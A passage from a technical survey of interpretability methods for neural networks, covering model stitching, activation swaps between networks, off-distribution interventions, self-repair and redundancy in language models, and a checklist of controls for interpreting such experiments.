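If the receiver misclassifies 8% of images and the joined network misclassifies 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

### Why the networks need an adapter

Suppose one network's first neuron responds to fur and its second to wheels, while another network has them the other way round. A cat produces the activations (3, 0) in the first network, but those activations would represent a car in the second. The two codes differ only in the order of their neurons. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers usually treat this order as arbitrary.

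A rotation can be equally harmless. If *R* rotates the activation *h*, and the next layer multiplies its input by the weights *W*, then

$$W h=(W R^{-1})(R h)$$

A network with the rotated code and the adjusted weights *WR*<sup>−1</sup> therefore computes the same thing as the original. This holds for any invertible matrix, not only rotations, so some researchers want to treat all representations related by such a matrix as equivalent. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Kornblith and others objected that this would make almost any two representations count as equivalent if a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs.

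The choice of adapter therefore defines what counts as the same representation. Bansal and colleagues use a linear map and apply the same one to every image position or token. A nonlinear adapter could create a match by itself, as nonlinear alignment maps do. Retraining the receiver's late layers would be even worse, since Bansal and colleagues found that this can make a random sender look as good as a trained one.

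### The first stitches

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method with image classifiers. Their receiver was AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of images from the ImageNet dataset. When they joined it to another network without an adapter, the error was over 99%. With a trained adapter, it depended on the sender's training data and on how many of its layers they used:

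| Layers from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and Places | Trained on Places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Places is a dataset of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, rather than objects. The first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the sender's training data, while the fifth was more specific to the task.

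Bansal and colleagues found smaller penalties with newer networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, joining networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave a penalty of at most 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, joining a network trained with labels and one trained without them gave a penalty of at most 5 points. Layers from a sender trained on more data could improve the receiver. As a control, they used a sender with random weights, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

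They argue that stitching is more informative than centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. CKA could be as low as 0 for networks that differed only in their starting weights. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation also lowers its CKA with the original, whereas an adapter can discard them. But discarding part of the sending network's representation can also hide real differences between the networks.

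### Late layers that fit into early ones

Bansal and colleagues joined networks only at matching depths. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every combination of blocks in 16 small image classifiers. Each sender layer fitted almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though the researchers had expected it to fit only the layer at about the same depth and perhaps a few neighbours. A joined network could still classify images accurately when a representation from near the end of one network was fed into the beginning of another. Random networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the adapters weren't powerful enough to solve the task alone.

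Two joined networks can give correct answers even if they don't share a representation. Suppose the receiver's early layer encodes how pointed an animal's ears are and how long its whiskers are, and later layers output "cat" if the two numbers add up to more than 1. Real cats give values such as (0.9, 0.4) or (0.3, 1.0). The sender's late layer encodes only the animal's class, with 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. If an adapter turns these into (2, 0) and (0, 0), the receiver gets every answer right, although the sender's layer doesn't encode ears or whiskers and no real cat produces (2, 0).

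Hernandez and colleagues suspected something like this and called it hacking. To test for it, they trained a second set of adapters to reproduce the receiver's normal activations. If the original adapters were hacking the receiver, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from those activations than the second set's outputs. They were usually further away, but not by nearly that much, so the test was inconclusive. The sender's late layers may also have kept more detail about the image than researchers usually assume.

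Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, had already distinguished these two ways to train an adapter. Task loss matching adjusts it to get the right output, while direct matching minimises the distance to the receiver's own activations:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_x\big\lVert s(A_{\le \ell}(x))-B_{\le m}(x)\big\rVert$$

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) favours direct matching. It found that task loss matching can score a layer as less similar to itself than to another layer, and attributes this to adapters that put the receiver in off-distribution states. Direct matching would expose the adapter in the cat example, because (2, 0) is far from the receiver's real activations. However, it also penalises differences that would not affect the receiver's later layers.

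### Networks that rely on different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks that they knew to be different. They added coloured backgrounds to pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to classify the colour and another to classify the digit. They trained the adapter on pictures where the background colour was always the same for a given digit. At every layer they tried, joining the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers produced a network that was more accurate than the digit network by itself.

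The colour network could still have passed along some information about shape, so the team removed the digits and trained the sender on plain patches of colour. The receiver learned from grey digits, and the adapter had to make it output "0" for one colour, "1" for another, and so on. The joined network got 100% right, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits.

Finally, they replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per category, and added noise to make 6,000 variants of each. These also fitted the digit network perfectly, because a linear adapter only has to turn each cluster into some pattern that the receiver classifies as the right digit.

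As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the last two experiments depart from ordinary stitching because the adapter learned a different task from the receiver's. But in all the experiments, including the first, which uses ordinary stitching, high accuracy may show only that the sender separates the categories.

They also measured the rank of the activations inside the receiver, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At some layers, the rank differed between senders that were equally compatible according to stitching. A difference in rank suggests that the receiver is processing different information, but equal ranks wouldn't show that the information is the same.

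### Checking what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter control. Two networks that rely on the same information should also ignore the same differences between images. For each training image *x*, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents the result, *x′*, almost exactly as it represents *x*:

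$$\frac{\lVert A_{\le \ell}(x')-A_{\le \ell}(x)\rVert}{\lVert A_{\le \ell}(x)\rVert}\le\rho$$

where ρ is a small tolerance. They train the adapter on the generated images, using the receiver's own responses to those images as the target, and test it on real ones.

Suppose the sender uses only colour, and the original picture shows a 0 on a red background. The generated image might be red with no digit in it. The sender can't distinguish the two images, but nothing in the generated one would lead a receiver that uses shape to answer "0". The adapter therefore never learns to connect red with "0", and the joined network fails on real pictures. If the training target were the original picture's label, the adapter would still learn that connection and the control would have no effect.

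The team tested this with CIFAR-10 classifiers. One sender had trained on images in which coloured pixels indicated the category, while the receiver had trained on normal images. Under ordinary stitching, the two scored as highly similar in the deep layers. With the generated images, their similarity quickly fell to chance, but it fell much less for a network that differed from the receiver only in its starting weights.

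They also looked for shortcuts that the adapter had found by itself. They trained adapters on images with coloured pixels that neither network had seen before, then swapped the pixel patterns between categories in the test images. If the joined network then agreed less with the receiver, the adapter was relying on the pixels. Ordinary adapters relied on them, but training on the generated images removed most of the effect.

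A low score on this test is harder to interpret than a high one, because two networks could use the same features of ordinary photographs and still respond differently to images made from noise. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image scored higher with one another than ordinary networks did. This fits earlier evidence that ordinary networks differ in which changes to an image they ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the method against.

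### Exchanging one variable between networks

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole vector, so the adapter needs only one workable state for each answer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, exchanges a chosen part instead. The method learns a rotation for each network, as distributed alignment search does for one. With *P* selecting the coordinates for the shared variable, the exchange from *A* into *B* is

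$$h_{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\big((I-P)\,Q_B h_B+P\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

The swap leaves all other information in the receiver's vector unchanged. In Grant's main task, a network receives up to 20 objects, then a signal to output the same number of response tokens. If the sender has counted five objects and the receiver three, the receiver should output five tokens after the swap.

The training includes swaps in both directions and swaps within each network, which discourage the rotations from using content that the network itself doesn't use. The reported score is for the swap direction that works worst. With these requirements, variable swaps needed about four dimensions in recurrent networks trained on the counting task, while an ordinary stitch was nearly perfect even with an adapter limited to two. Grant shows mathematically that a stitch can also draw on activation directions that have no effect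 on the sender's own output.

The method gave low scores between a recurrent network and a transformer, although their hidden states were similar as measured by CKA. The recurrent network stores a running count, while the transformer recomputes the count from earlier tokens at each step, so changing one of the transformer's states doesn't change what it will count next. The low scores therefore reflect where the networks keep the information and don't show that they encode numbers differently. Better evidence on encoding comes from recurrent networks trained to output the exact count, the count rounded to a multiple of 3, or its remainder after division by 4. Each kind had a single variable for number, but it transferred less well between kinds.

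Grant also compared language models fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Toxic models matched other toxic models better than they matched non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models matched both kinds about equally well. As Grant acknowledges, the method doesn't guarantee that the learned subspaces are free of irrelevant content.

### Exchanges that need no adapter

Post-training is further training that starts from a base language model's weights, so neurons usually keep the same roles in the base and post-trained models. An experimenter can therefore join the two models directly, without an adapter that might itself produce the solution. Zhou (2026) checked this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by fitting a rotation between such models, which changed the average result across five pairs only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits.

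Zhou joins the early layers (*U*) and late layers (*V*) of a base model *B* and its descendant *D* in all four combinations. The score *Y* is the logit of the token the descendant prefers minus the logit of the token the base model prefers. The interaction is

$$C=\big[Y(U_D,V_D)-Y(U_D,V_B)\big]-\big[Y(U_B,V_D)-Y(U_B,V_B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the descendant's late layers when they follow its own early layers, and the second is their effect when they follow the base model's early layers.

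| Models | After the base model's early layers | After the descendant's own | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers therefore work about as well with input from a model that never had the maths training, while the instruction-tuned models' late layers depend on changes in their earlier layers.

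The same behaviour can involve either arrangement. Zhou fine-tuned two versions of each of two base models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON. One version received requests in ordinary language and the other in invented codes. The interaction was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits higher in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the base model's early layers can't interpret the codes and so don't give the late layers the information they need. A hybrid can therefore fail even if both models represent information in the same format.

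*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) builds such hybrids of speech models in both directions and at every possible boundary. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also joins models in both directions, to find out why post-training makes language models worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes and simple word counts separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't. Post-training lowered the models' sensitivity score, d′, by 0.34 on average across six model families. A d′ of 0 means that a model ranks the texts at random, and a negative d′ means that it tends to rank human texts as more AI-like.

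In two models with 32 layers, the decline on textbook summaries came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers:

| Network | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Early base layers, late fine-tuned layers | +0.59 (first 8) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| Early fine-tuned layers, late base layers | −0.50 (first 8) | −0.48 (first 6) |

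The early layers largely determined the result. Laubrock then exchanged activations at selected tokens in layer 16. Exchanging the activations at the text tokens changed almost nothing, but exchanging those at the question and answer cue that followed transferred the full difference in both directions. By mid-depth, the models therefore differed in how they used the text when processing the question. In Apertus's lower layers, however, the activations at the text tokens carried part of the difference.

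Some hybrids also scored outside the range of their two parents. The Apertus hybrid at −0.50 did worse than both, and one with only the first layer fine-tuned did better than both, at +0.73. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 fell reliably outside their parents' range. On a control task about facts, where fine-tuning had barely changed performance, the hybrids stayed within or close to that range. But the models did that task well, while their judgments of the summaries were close to chance, so a small disturbance could reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that the right control would be another near-chance judgment that fine-tuning had left unchanged.

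Effects were much larger in a second task, so small disturbances matter less there. Both base models were poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.20 in OLMo 2 and from about −0.9 to 4.15 in Apertus. The improvement remained when the first 8 layers came from the base model and disappeared when the first 16 did, so it depended on layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations over the statement at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement to the base model. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how that model represented the statement as well as how it used the representation. In Apertus, the same kind of copying never transferred more than 23%.

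## Checking whether a result means what it seems to mean

When a swap transfers only a small part of a change, as in Apertus, the rest may be elsewhere in the network, or it may be at the same site but take effect only if other activations change too. Successful swaps can be just as hard to interpret, because the network may have produced the predicted answer through a pathway it does not normally use.

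### How a swap creates an off-distribution state

Swapping a whole vector inserts one from an ordinary run, so only its combination with the rest of the base run can be unusual. Swapping part of a vector can make the vector itself unusual. Suppose all ordinary activations at a site lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If the donor is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), taking the first number from the donor and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

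Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that exchanging single coordinates between two points in a convex region (one without dents or gaps) can produce a point outside it. The only exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Exchanging single coordinates between enough pairs of activations will therefore usually produce some that are off-distribution.

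They then measured how far three common methods moved activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method adds the average difference between two conditions, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding tags. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the last is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). Their main measure was the earth mover's distance. For two sets of *N* activations, it amounts to pairing them up so that the average distance is as small as possible:

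$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{\pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i-\hat h_{\pi(i)}\big\rVert$$

Here *h* is an ordinary activation, *ĥ* is an altered one and π is the pairing. If the ordinary values are 0 and 2 and the altered ones are 1 and 5, the best pairing gives distances of 1 and 3, so the result is their average, 2. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

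### Harmless and harmful changes

An off-distribution state is harmless to many claims if its unusual features don't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other doesn't change its output. The change could still mislead someone studying how each number contributes to the sum.

The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, like the dormant ones that Makelov and colleagues described. In Grant and colleagues' example, an activation of four numbers feeds three hidden units:

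$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$

$$u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. To change the answer from B to A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ | Answer |
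|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B1 after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B2 after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both altered inputs give the predicted answer, but B1 does so only through *u*₃, which is inactive on all four ordinary inputs. B1's success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A. B2 uses *u*₁, as A1 does. Grant and colleagues attribute the patch's success to the hidden unit, but this is true only of B1.

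A harmful change can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the example, the network can give a third answer, C, if another part of the context supplies a value above 1. After the change to B1, any value above 0.75 is enough to produce C. An experimenter who tested only contexts with values of 0.75 or less would see the expected answer every time.

### A training loss that keeps swaps closer to ordinary activations

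To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of DAS, adapting a loss from Grant's work on exchanging variables between networks. Suppose a swap should produce an activation that represents "five" and "red". The penalty compares the result with *h*<sub>CL</sub>, the average activation on ordinary inputs that really have both values:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{DAS}}+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\mathrm{CL}})\right)$$

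In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Another version of the penalty, which applies only to the learned subspaces, was tested on a small network with ten classes. Training with this penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training. Accuracy was above 99% with both methods, but the alignments trained with the penalty transferred better to classes left out of training.

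The method needs ordinary inputs with every combination of values that a swap can produce. The language model's dataset had few such inputs, so the team had to generate them. The penalty also reduces both harmless and harmful changes, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

### Why distance doesn't reveal a wrong mechanism

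In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. After each successful intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

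Liu and Chen scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two measures of distance from ordinary activations scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more ordinary than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small change flip the answer, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one. On subject-verb agreement, the same two measures never exceeded 0.62.

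Their own test examines the later layers instead. It repeats the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. The score is the part of the logit difference (LD) that disappears, relative to its typical size:

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{in range}})\big)}{\text{typical }|\mathrm{LD}|}$$

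Suppose the logit difference is 3 after the intervention and 1 when the neurons are also kept within their normal ranges, and its typical size in ordinary runs is 2. The score is then (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which means that activity outside the normal ranges contributed as much to the logit difference as an ordinary run typically produces in total.

This test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. When the pathways used unusual combinations of individually normal values, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also checks for unusual combinations usually did better, but its AUROC was only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

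DAS was especially likely to find the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the more visible kind of planted pathway. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen cut that share from nearly all to under 5% by penalising unusual activity in later layers, and the swaps still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring about pathways that push neurons outside those ranges, but not about pathways that use unusual combinations of activations. When Liu and Chen planted pathways of the second kind, the same measure caught at most 2.6% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism.

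### Later components that compensate

A swap can also fail even though the network uses the content at that site. One reason is self-repair, in which later components partly make up for a change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this happens across many later layers, although the repair is imperfect and noisy.

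*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output, and eight others are known backups.

| Change to the network | Right name's logit minus the other name's |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Remove the three main heads | 2.29 |
| Remove them and hold the backups at their original outputs | About 1.72 |

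When the main heads were removed, the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the difference fell by only 0.28, which makes the main heads look almost irrelevant. Holding the backups at their original outputs blocked that increase and lowered the difference by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads at their original outputs lowered it by an average of 0.27, with much more variation. These experiments removed heads, but later components can also respond to a swap, because they read the altered activation.

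The backups usually aren't known in advance. Gong and colleagues look for them by removing each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the main heads. Removing a backup should have a larger effect the second time. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network.

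An experimenter should hold only the suspected backups fixed, not every later component, and report the result with and without this control. If a site contains an intermediate result, later layers have to respond to the new value to produce the counterfactual answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups react to damage at all. They think that some later components always push against an earlier one, and that this opposition simply weakens when the earlier signal does. To test this, they moved an activation gradually from its base value (λ = 1) to its donor value (λ = −1). Within this range, a later component's contribution to the base answer was close to a straight line:

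$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 in the base run, 1 at the halfway point and 3 after the full swap. It appears to switch from counting against the base answer to counting for it, although its rule does not change.

On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative like the one above. Ahmad and colleagues chose these 81 single neurons or directions because they raise or lower words related to truth, so the count doesn't show how common such opposition is. Holding the later components fixed is a useful control under either explanation.

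### Several components with the same content

A swap can also fail because other components already supply the same content, as in an OR circuit. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a clear example from the name-completion task. They used head 9.9, one of the three main heads, and a corrupted prompt with different names and no repeated name. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but damaging it in the good run lowered it by only 0.294. They call the gap between these effects the interaction:

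$$\mathrm{INT}=\text{effect of damaging}-\text{effect of restoring}=0.294-2.575=-2.281$$

The large negative value means that the head matters much less when the rest of the network is also processing the good prompt.

An experimenter can check for redundancy by exchanging the suspected copies together. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. But a larger intervention can have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues damaged the 26 heads of the known circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Damaging all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the other 118 heads, which help when the circuit is intact, hurt when it is damaged.

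Knowing that a head is labeled a "backup" also isn't enough to predict how it behaves. Four of the eight backup heads work much like the main ones, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were damaged. The effect of another backup, head 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were damaged.

Using similar base and donor prompts makes these interactions smaller. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, damaging and restoring ranked the heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts in a name-completion task, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

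### A site or unit that is too small

Liu and Chen's tests of unmodified models also suggest how much a narrow swap can miss. In Pythia-6.9B, they first used DAS to find one direction that controlled the answer. They then repeated the search, excluding both that direction and the activations' largest principal component. The new swaps still succeeded on 24% to 33% of prompts, depending on the task. When they excluded the 32 largest components, success fell to between 1% and 9%.

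The most likely explanation is that the relevant information occupies more than one direction, so a swap along a single direction can leave enough of the base value in place to preserve the old answer. None of the 2,232 successes with one component excluded depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges, although unusual combinations could have gone undetected.

The control is to enlarge the swapped unit in steps, first adding directions and then token positions, and to compare each step with random units of the same size. The extra positions can matter, as they did when McCoy and colleagues changed words' roles. If replacing the whole vector at every relevant token also fails, that is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis about that layer.

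### BOUNDED-RS

Researchers often combine probes, swaps and controls without saying in advance what pattern of results would support which claim. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, propose a set of rules for this, called BOUNDED-RS. It addresses the question about reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. Each hypothesis gets one of four verdicts:

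| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The tests don't reliably find the proposed representation |
| Present-only | The representation is decodable, but the tests don't show that the network uses it |
| Causal-use | The representation is decodable, changing it has the predicted effect, and the validity checks pass |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, contradictory or too close to call |

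The network has to translate a sentence into a formula that identifies who acts (the agent), who is acted on (the theme) and which adjective describes each. Cao and Wang built 96 matched sets of seven sentences. Every set has a simple active sentence and a target sentence with the same meaning, which may be passive or contain a relative clause. The other five replace the agent, replace the theme, replace both, exchange their roles or exchange their adjectives.

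They trained T5-small, a small transformer that converts one text into another, on 64 of the sets and kept 32 for testing. The training sentences included passives and relative clauses but never both together. The network had to combine them for the first time in the test, and it got every test sentence right.

After checking with a probe that the roles are decodable, the protocol uses three kinds of intervention:

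- **Interchange** copies the representation of a role between matched sentences and checks whether the output changes as predicted.
- **Necessity** removes or weakens the representation and checks whether this damages the relevant part of the output more than a control does.
- **Repair** copies the representation from the simple sentence into the target sentence with the same meaning. In 28 of the 96 sets these two sentences are identical, so only 68 sets give a real test.

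For example, one set scored 0.512 on interchange, compared with 0.181 for the strongest control, and 0.464 on repair, compared with 0.161. Both advantages exceeded the threshold of 0.245, which Cao and Wang had fixed using networks built so that particular verdicts would be correct. The set scored 0.276 on necessity, compared with 0.058. It also passed the validity checks, which require realistic internal states and effects on the sentences where the hypothesis predicts them. Its verdict was therefore causal-use. However, Cao and Wang don't explain how they score realism, which is an important gap given how poorly distance detected wrong mechanisms in Liu and Chen's tests.

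Tests on the full dataset also indicated that T5-small causally uses representations of words in their roles. They did not support the alternative hypothesis that the network relies on geometric relations spread across its activations. None of the 36 candidate relations passed, but the network could still use kinds of geometric structure that the search didn't cover.

To test the protocol, Cao and Wang applied it to 41 cases where they knew whether the network used the representation. The network used it in 7 cases and not in the other 34.

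| Rule for concluding that the network uses a representation | False causal verdicts | True cases found |
|---|---|---|
| The representation is decodable | 13 of 34 | 7 of 7 |
| An intervention has an effect, without validity checks | 7 of 34 | 7 of 7 |
| Full BOUNDED-RS | 1 of 34 | 7 of 7 |

The full protocol is clearly better than assuming that the network uses any information that can be decoded from its activations. Its advantage over unchecked interventions comes partly from not always giving a verdict. It returned "undetermined" in six cases, and the network didn't use the representation in any of them. The sample is also small, and one error in 34 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

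The protocol was least reliable at recognising present-only cases. It identified one of two in the tests of word roles and one of three in the tests of geometric relations. Both main verdicts held in T5-base, a larger version of the network, but Cao and Wang haven't tried the protocol on large language models or other architectures. The sentences are synthetic, including those from an outside benchmark, where two of three training runs received a causal-use verdict. The protocol can only test mechanisms that someone has already proposed.

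### Checks to ask for

The last column gives the strongest claim that a result supports until someone has run the check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check to ask for | Strongest claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated donor or a random change has a similar effect | General disturbance | Subtract the effect of a control of the same size | The output depends on the site |
| Exchanging a learned direction gives the predicted answer | A hidden pathway | Keep later neurons within their ranges from ordinary runs with the same answer | The direction can control the answer |
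| A direction works but the whole vector doesn't | The direction is dormant in ordinary runs | Measure whether it varies with the variable on ordinary inputs | The direction can steer the output |
| A nonlinear map scores almost perfectly | The map supplies the solution | Train the same map on a random network, and test it on new values | Some map fits the tested pairs |
| A stitched network is accurate | The adapter does too much | Train the adapter on inputs that look the same to the sender but differ in what it ignores | The sender's activations separate the categories |
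| A swap succeeds at the best of many sites | Repeated attempts | Fix the site in advance and use new inputs | Some site works for each counted example |
| A probe finds the variable but swaps do little | The network ignores it, or later components compensate | Repeat the swap with suspected backups held at their original outputs | The variable is decodable |
| Restoring a component has a large effect but damaging it doesn't | Other components supply the same content | Exchange the suspected copies together | The component can supply the content, but the network doesn't depend on it alone |
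| Swapping one neuron, direction or token fails | The unit or site is too small | Enlarge it in steps, with random units of equal size for comparison | That unit alone doesn't control the answer |
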